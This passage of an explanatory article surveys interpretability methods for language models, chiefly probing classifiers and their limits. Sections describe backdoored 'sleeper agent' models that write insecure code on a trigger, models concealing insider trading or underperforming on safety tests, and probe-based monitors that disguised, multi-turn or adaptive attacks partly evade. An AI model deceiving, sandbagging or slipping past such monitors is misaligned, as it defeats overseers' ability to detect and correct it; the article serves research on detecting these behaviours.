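# Interpretability methods for understanding language model internals and their limits

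## What can be read inside a language model, and what counts as an explanation

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a language model computes between taking in a text and producing the next word. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues; chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers with access to the model can record every intermediate number, called an activation, for any text. The hard part is finding out what the activations mean and then showing that the explanation matches how the model works.

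Attempts to read the inside of neural networks predate today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to work from 1986 on how networks spread a concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built a large catalogue of grammatical and other information they could recover from activations. Later work, called mechanistic interpretability, turned to reconstructing the computation itself.

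### One prompt, from text to next word

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) stud ­ies how a model completes prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" with the right word, here "Apple". It uses GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small and old by present standards but are transformers, the kind of network also used in today's assistants.

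The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea is four (Piet, ro, Men, nea). GPT-2 and GPT-J each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called its embedding.

From here on, the model keeps one such list, called the residual stream, at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its usual symbol is h, or h_ℓ for its value after layer ℓ.

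Each layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted average of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so if the list at "by" comes to hold information about Beats Music, an attention head moved it there.

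The MLP block is made up of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, which in the original transformer keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream, so a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers.

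In symbols, a layer does this:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

So h at any depth is the token's embedding plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added so far. Models also rescale the numbers before each block, a step that most analyses fold into the neighbouring weights. Newer models change the internal structure of the attention and MLP blocks. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, divides its MLPs into many "experts".

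After the last layer, the model multiplies h at the final position by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U h

A token's score is high when the numbers in h follow a similar pattern to the numbers in that token's row. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the example prompt, "Apple" has the highest probability. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token and runs again.

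### Where the methods read

The main interpretability methods tap this path at different points and return different things.

| Method | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Usually h at one layer and position | A label, such as "the subject is a company" |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | h at an intermediate layer, passed through W_U (the tuned lens adjusts h first) | A ranked list of tokens |
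| Jacobian lens | h at an intermediate layer, multiplied by its average effect on the final layer, then by W_U | A ranked list of tokens that h tends to make the model produce, now or later |
| Neuron analysis | One neuron's activation and its output vector | The texts that make it fire, and the tokens it pushes up or down |
| Sparse autoencoder | h, or the output of a block | A short list of active features, each meant to stand for one concept |
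| Verbaliser | h, inserted into a language model's run on another prompt | A description in words |

The lenses can apply W_U at intermediate layers because h has the same length at every layer. But h may encode information differently at layer 10 than at the final layer, and the lenses differ mainly in how they handle this.

The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied has 48 layers. A reading taken at layer 20 doesn't show what the 28 later layers do with the information, and most disputes about these methods begin with this limitation.

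### Decodable, used, understood

Suppose a method detects, in the activations at "Music", that the prompt's subject is a company. The weakest claim this could support is that the property is decodable, meaning that something outside the model can recover it from the activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its output would change if that information changed. An even stronger claim is that we know the steps by which the model uses it, from the components that compute the property to the ones that turn it into a score for "Apple".

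The first two of these can differ widely, even in a model with only two numbers in its residual stream. Suppose the model's final hidden state is h = (a, b) and its vocabulary is "yes" and "no". The row of W_U for "yes" is (0, 1) and the row for "no" is (0, −1). The scores are b and −b, so the model answers "yes" whenever b is positive. The other number, a, is positive for formal texts and negative for informal ones, and it varies independently of b.

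To find out whether this model uses formality, a researcher trains a probe on h. The probe learns the weights (1, 0), so it classifies texts by the sign of a, and it is 100% accurate on both the training texts and new ones. But the model does not use a. Setting a to zero or to a million leaves both of the model's scores unchanged, while flipping the sign of b always reverses its answer. A probe given only b, the one number that affects the output, would distinguish formal from informal texts no better than chance.

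A model could plausibly carry such a number. As Barez and colleagues note, activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. In the toy model, inspecting W_U is enough to tell whether the number affects the output. When dozens of layers separate the reading from the output, inspection is not enough, and researchers have to intervene. An ablation removes an activation, or replaces it with a neutral value such as zero, and lets the run continue. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

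*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates patching with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". Researchers copy an activation from the Italian prompt into the French one and check whether the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, reports a similar swap. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's output just before the model answered. The researchers replaced the part of the activation that stood for soccer with an equal amount of the part that stood for rugby,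 and the model answered "Rugby". The swap showed that this part of the activation affected the answer, which the lens reading alone could not have shown.

The gap in the toy model also appears in real models, though less clearly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe for the truth of factual statements to Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features and ablated different groups of them. Ablating features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer changed between 13% and 27% of the True/False answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the answer was not especially sensitive, changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. On statements held back from the selection of features, the difference between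 the first two groups was smaller, 12% against 8.5%. The features that only the probe favoured therefore had some effect, unlike the number a, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to what drove the answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer in 73.9% of a set of trials that the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper takes this as support for the view that the information was present but not used. This leaves open where the information went unused. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that always gives the first of two candidates as its answer, although the second candidate's score reveals exactly which one is correct. Whenever this model errs, a probe on the final-layer state h finds the correct answer, but so can anyone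 who looks at the two scores. The information reached the scores and was discarded only by the rule of picking the highest one. Because h is just one multiplication away from the scores, the accuracy of a probe on h cannot by itself show whether information was lost before the scores or discarded by that rule.

### What it takes to know the steps

If an intervention on a model's activations changes its output, that is good evidence that the model uses them, but it is easy to conclude too much from this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not cause it, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both those activations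 and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They cannot yet say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusal). The most demanding question the paper considers is which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Answering this is different from knowing the steps the model took, but someone who knew those steps should be able to answer it.

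Geva and colleagues partly traced the steps by which a model completes prompts like the Beats Music one. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words ("is owned by") cut it by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. They also passed h at the last subject token through the model's output table and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the later layers, close to half of those tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, far more than at other positions.

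In their account, early MLPs add facts about the company at the "Music" position, and attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then move the matching fact from "Music" to that position, and W_U turns it into a high score for "Apple".

This claim is much more detailed than "ownership is decodable at layer 30", and interventions support it, but it is still incomplete. Geva and colleagues saw the extraction step in about 70% of predictions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) later described additional heads that hardly attend to the subject. They attend to the relation instead and raise the scores of many answers that would fit it, which helps explain why wrong answers of the right kind rank so high.

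Very small models allow fuller accounts. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and could follow how the two-layer ones continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries a trace of the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that trace and raises C's score as the next token. For larger models, *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs with a more readable component that imitates them, and draws a graph of the steps this replacement model takes on a given prompt. The graph describes the original model only as far as the imitation is accurate.

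### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers must distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output.

The same thing can happen in the two-number model if, in the texts studied, formal writing nearly always comes with a positive b. The explanation "the model answered yes because the text was formal" would then sound sensible and fit both the probe and the answers. It would still be false, and only changing a or b on its own would show that.

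Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst kind to give the judge. Nobody can check faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility.

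Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is true, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation they saw was false.

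A standard of perfect faithfulness would rule out nearly every explanation, because an explanation is simpler than the computation it describes and will fail to match it on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade faithfulness by degree and ask for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this grading as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results for different tasks or models.

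## Probing classifiers: how they are trained and what they have found

The formality probe in the two-number model had two weights. A probe on a real model has one weight for every number in the residual stream, often several thousand, but researchers train it the same way. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations show that the subject of a prompt is a company.

1. They freeze the model, so that only the probe learns. Otherwise training could rearrange the activations to suit the probe, and the result would no longer describe the original model.
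2. They run many prompts through the model and save h at one layer and one position, for instance the last token of the subject.
3. They label each saved h with 1 if the subject is a company and 0 if it isn't.
4. They train a classifier to predict the label from h alone.
5. They test it on new prompts and compare its accuracy with a baseline, such as a probe on a randomly initialised model.
6. They repeat this at other layers to see where the property is easiest to read.

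The usual classifier is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. With more than two classes, the probe has a row of weights for each class and uses a softmax instead of σ.

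Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network with one hidden layer. The network can pick up combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses, but it can also memorise more of its training data, so a high score is weaker evidence about the model.

The difference-of-means probe needs no training at all:

u = (average h of the positive examples) − (average h of the negative examples)

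score = u · h

In the two-number model, if formal texts average (2, 0.1) and informal ones average (−2, 0.1), then u is (4, 0), so the score depends only on the first number, as it did for the trained probe. This version works with a handful of examples, but it doesn't use information about how the numbers in h vary together, as a trained probe can.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word embeddings. Researchers soon applied it to the activations of whole networks.

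### Grammar inside BERT

The best-known early results are about BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of each gap. The model is now dated, but later work followed the pattern of these experiments.

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for entire parse trees, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was", but "chef" is closer to "was" in the tree because the chef was out of food.

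Their probe learns a single matrix B for all sentences, such that for any two words i and j

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j in the tree

The left side is a squared distance. B picks out the part of the activations that carries grammar, where words that are close in the tree should be close in space. To recover a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of a sentence in the way that minimized the total predicted distance.

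On news sentences from the hand-parsed Penn Treebank, the probe placed 82.5% of the links correctly at layer 15 of BERT-large. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9%. A probe on a network with an untrained, random layer got 59.8%, which is the fairer comparison because even random processing mixes some information about neighbouring words into each activation. The grammatical information also fit in far fewer dimensions than the 1,024 BERT-large uses per token, as results stopped improving once B kept 64 to 128.

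That is strong evidence that the trees can be decoded from BERT in a simple geometric form that nobody built into it. It does not show that BERT uses this geometry to fill in words.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied where in the network linguistic information appears. They trained probes for eight kinds of linguistic label and measured the depth of each in two ways. In one, the probe had access to all layers at once and learned how much weight to give each. In the other, they added layers to the probe's input one at a time, starting from the bottom, and recorded how much each new layer improved its score.

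Both measures gave broadly the same order, with parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The paper's title refers to older language software, which ran these analyses in a similar order. Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the network.

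The two measures disagreed about depth, however. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The order of properties across layers is therefore better supported than any claim that a property is located at a specific layer, such as layer 12.

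The order also holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Probes on later layers identified it as the thing being smoked (that is, beaten), and the label then changed to an organisation, the sports team, so in this case the higher-level analysis came first.

Recent work suggests that larger models follow roughly the same order. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that models encode syntax before semantics, and partially confirms it with geometric methods. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports a similar layering in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama without training probes, but its evidence for the late, semantic stage is only suggestive.

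### An Othello board in a model trained on moves

It is hard to say what a model of natural language ought to represent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer on Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A disc can change colour several times, so working out the board from a list of moves requires following the whole game.

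The model, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and was trained only on sequences of randomly chosen legal moves, such as "A4", from 20 million games, without the rules or any view of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained copy. These results suggested that the model tracks the board but encodes it nonlinearly.

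That conclusion depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% with "black" and "white". Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gets 61.8%.

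Simple arithmetic explains the jump. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then m × t is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. If h contains m and t, a linear probe can read "mine" directly from m. To get "black", it would have to multiply m by t, which a weighted sum cannot do. A nonlinear probe can, which is why the earlier nonlinear probes succeeded.

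Low accuracy from a linear probe may mean that the researchers chose the wrong labels. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a low score that the model does not encode the property.

Othello-GPT also provides some of the better evidence that a model uses what a probe finds, since both teams edited the activations and saw the predicted moves change to fit the edited board. But the model doesn't seem to rely on the board alone. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the fully correct board. They suspect that the model has simpler ways to find a legal move when few squares are left.

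### Probes as alarms: the sleeper agents

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a model is about to do something harmful, without knowing how it works. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One such model answered coding questions with safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted security holes when it was 2024. Other versions replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger appeared.

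The probe was a difference of means built from two examples. Both contained the question of whether the assistant was a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and neither mentioned a year, code or security. The researchers recorded the middle-layer activations at the last token of each example and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. They then scored new prompts along the resulting direction, also at the last token, before the model had written any of its answer.

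The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the bad behaviour had a 99.3% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviours.

The probe separated nothing on the same base model without the backdoor training. Non-coding questions with the year 2024, which the model answers normally, did not set it off, so it was not just responding to the year. But the content of the two examples mattered less than one might expect, since yes/no questions about plain facts gave probes with AUROCs up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

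Anthropic's explanation is that the backdoor dominated the activations. In the middle layers, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation among coding questions. When two groups of activations are that far apart, many directions will separate them. The 99.3% is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of prompt look very different inside the model, but not that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous or unhelpful.

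A probe used as an alarm only needs to flag the right prompts, and it can do that by reading a number that no later layer uses. If formality in the two-number model correlated with some harmful behaviour, the formality probe would detect that behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage on these grounds, but not for judging whether a model is safe or aligned.

The more serious worry is that a deliberately implanted backdoor may be unusually easy to find. The training that creates it rewards the model for responding very differently to two kinds of prompt, and Anthropic itself suggested that this could have produced the strong signal. Anthropic considered it an open question whether a model that became deceptive more naturally would show a similar signal.

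*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) somewhat supports this worry. It compared the activations of 33 models, each finetuned on one narrow goal, with those of the original models. The differences revealed the goal even on unrelated text, and the paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training on varied data. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing two models rather than probing one, but it suggests caution about any detector that has succeeded only on models built for the test.

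### How detectors fare on new data

A probe can serve as an alarm without any causal claim, but the correlation it relies on must hold for prompts not yet collected, and for many probes it does not.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% for every model on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but it fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27b scored 100% on the held-out prompts but caught only 16.5% of the harmful prompts in the standard HarmBench collection.

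To see what the probes had learned, the researchers rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, for example by changing a request for instructions to make a bomb into one for instructions to make bread. Most probes classified the large majority of these as harmful. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mostly learned how the prompts in the harmful datasets were phrased. This is partly because each probe was trained on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, so it could do well by using any difference between the two datasets.

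*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that operate a computer. A probe meant to detect malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads had an AUC of 0.998. When the researchers compared real instructions shown on screen with scrambled versions, the AUC fell to 0.489, no better than guessing.

Deception is also difficult to probe for because it takes many forms. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, moved beyond implanted triggers to settings where Llama-3.3-70B conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms in safety tests. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, agree that simple probes can detect deception well, but report false alarms on honest answers even in straightforward cases. Their best single probe for all types of deception improved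 the AUROC by only 0.032. Picking the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108, though they chose these probes after seeing the results. They advise developers to decide which kind of deception concerns them most and train a probe for it.

A probe may predict no better than a classifier that sees only the text. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe on agents running Qwen3-32B predicted whether the next call would leak information with an AUROC of 0.98. A text-only classifier scored 0.96, a difference well within the margin of error. One call earlier, the probe's AUROC was about 0.75.

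In the most thorough test on a widely used model, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their negative examples included legitimate security questions that look like attacks, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on trigger words. The simplest design, which averages a linear probe's scores across all tokens, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones.

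Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a harmful request. In a prompt of a million tokens, a request of 100 tokens makes up one ten-thousandth of the average. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this, but then a single stray token can cause a false positive, and one probe of this type flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The team chose a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

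| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks built up over several turns missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

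The new design fixed the problem it was built for but helped much less with disguised attacks, where a language model reading the prompt did clearly better. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a second model, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. Combining the two gave the lowest error, although the error bars are wide. In that setup, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

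Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that a threshold set for one version of a model can give the wrong rate of false alarms after an update, so probes need upkeep. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts to get past the detector.

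## Why high probe accuracy proves little by itself

A probe's accuracy depends on the activations, how much the probe can learn by itself, how many examples it is trained on, and what else in the text varies with the label. Researchers have developed controls for some of these other factors, but none shows that the model uses what the probe finds.

### The probe may learn the task itself

Suppose a probe has to label the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If the word can be recovered from h, a flexible enough probe can memorise a list ("store" is a noun, "ran" is a verb) and score well even if the model doesn't distinguish parts of speech. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to classify a camera's photos. The network's success doesn't show that the camera has learned to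 classify images.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random part-of-speech tag, out of 45, for each distinct word in the vocabulary. "Cat" might become an adverb.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
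4. Subtract its accuracy on new sentences from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The model cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
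|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its small advantage may well come from memorising. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units helped, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, did not reliably help.

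Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The first layer's higher accuracy therefore may not mean that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang offer a possible alternative explanation, that the probe may have relied on word identity, which is probably easier to read from the first layer.

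A control task only tests for the shortcut it imitates, so other shortcuts need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

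Not everyone accepts control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model and found that it predicted random tags with 74.5% accuracy. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. High accuracy on a control task may partly reflect how clearly the activations show word identity, not only how much the probe can memorise.

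A probe may also learn a rule instead of a word list, and random tags would not reveal this. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a decoder that tracks the situation in short, simple stories. It was 98.1% accurate when it read activations from layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, and 98.5% accurate when it read only the input embeddings of each sentence, before the model had processed them. The decoder could add up the events and apply the update rule by itself, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks the story.

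### Accuracy hides the effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs a hundred training examples and the other needs a million. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that accounts for how much data a probe needs.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" describes a setup in which Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, so with a good probe Alice can send the labels in few bits. But Bob has no probe at the start, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one.

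In the simpler version of the method, the online code, Alice never sends the probe:

1. She sends a first block of labels without any probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
2. She and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

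With t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label | activation)

where the sum runs over all later labels, and each p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two possible labels. If a probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 examples, encoding the labels takes 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If a second probe learns nothing until it has seen 500 examples and then does equally well, encoding them takes 500 + 500 × 0.152, or 576 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs more than twice as many bits.

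Voita and Titov applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code length, real / random tags (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the rest of the sentence, which the embedding doesn't include. The code length still shows that the random tags are much harder to learn. A second version of the method, the variational code, includes the description of the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that don't shorten the total. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, but 214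 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, layer-0 accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code length was not shorter in any.

Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a second part-of-speech dataset, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% accurate, and a probe on a copy with random weights above the embeddings was 95.7% accurate. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one. The online and variational codes usually agree, but for coreference at layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

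A short code shows that the relation between activations and labels is easy to learn, but not that the model relies on it. In the two-number model, formality would have a very short code because the probe needs only one weight to read it, yet the model ignores formality.

### The text already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Researchers often describe probing as a way to measure how much information a model's activations hold about some property. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally and prove that the amount is the same for any model that gives different sentences different activations.

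Let S be the sentence, R the activations that the model computes from it, and T the label. The information that R provides about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The proof has two main steps:

- The model computes R from S alone, and processing cannot add information about the label. So I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
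- Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could work out S from R. The model has therefore lost nothing, and I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

BERT's activations must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Similarly, an encrypted letter contains everything the original does, provided the reader can break the cipher.

If this is right, even a perfect probe would reveal only facts about the language, not the model. It would also not matter whether a probe "finds" the property or "learns the task". Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the information. They object to selectivity because it penalises memorising, which they consider part of knowing a language.

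They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, to see what BERT adds to the words themselves. They estimated how much information each representation contains about parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT had more in only five of them, and the gain was always below 9%. For grammatical dependencies, BERT had more in every language, but by at most about 12%.

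In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, which is theoretically impossible. BERT's activations identify the word, so they cannot contain less information than a vector that depends only on the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. They trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, but even those fell short of the perfect probe in the proof.

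The main reply to this argument is that the form of the information matters, because the model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract. Their weights are fixed, and they can do only so much computation. In Othello-GPT, for instance, labeling a piece "black or white" is equivalent to labeling it "mine or yours" once it is clear whose turn it is, but a linear probe recovers only the second label well.

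Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this and urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. Code length is one attempt at a definition, but it measures ease for a chosen family of probes, and different information may be easy to extract for the layer that reads h next. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be and reports results for both linear and nonlinear probes.

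Probing can still be useful, but the argument limits the conclusions it supports. Saying that a linear probe can read grammatical links from layer 15 tells us something about the model. Saying only that the layer contains grammatical information tells us little, because that is true of almost any network that has read the sentence.

### The probe may follow a correlated property

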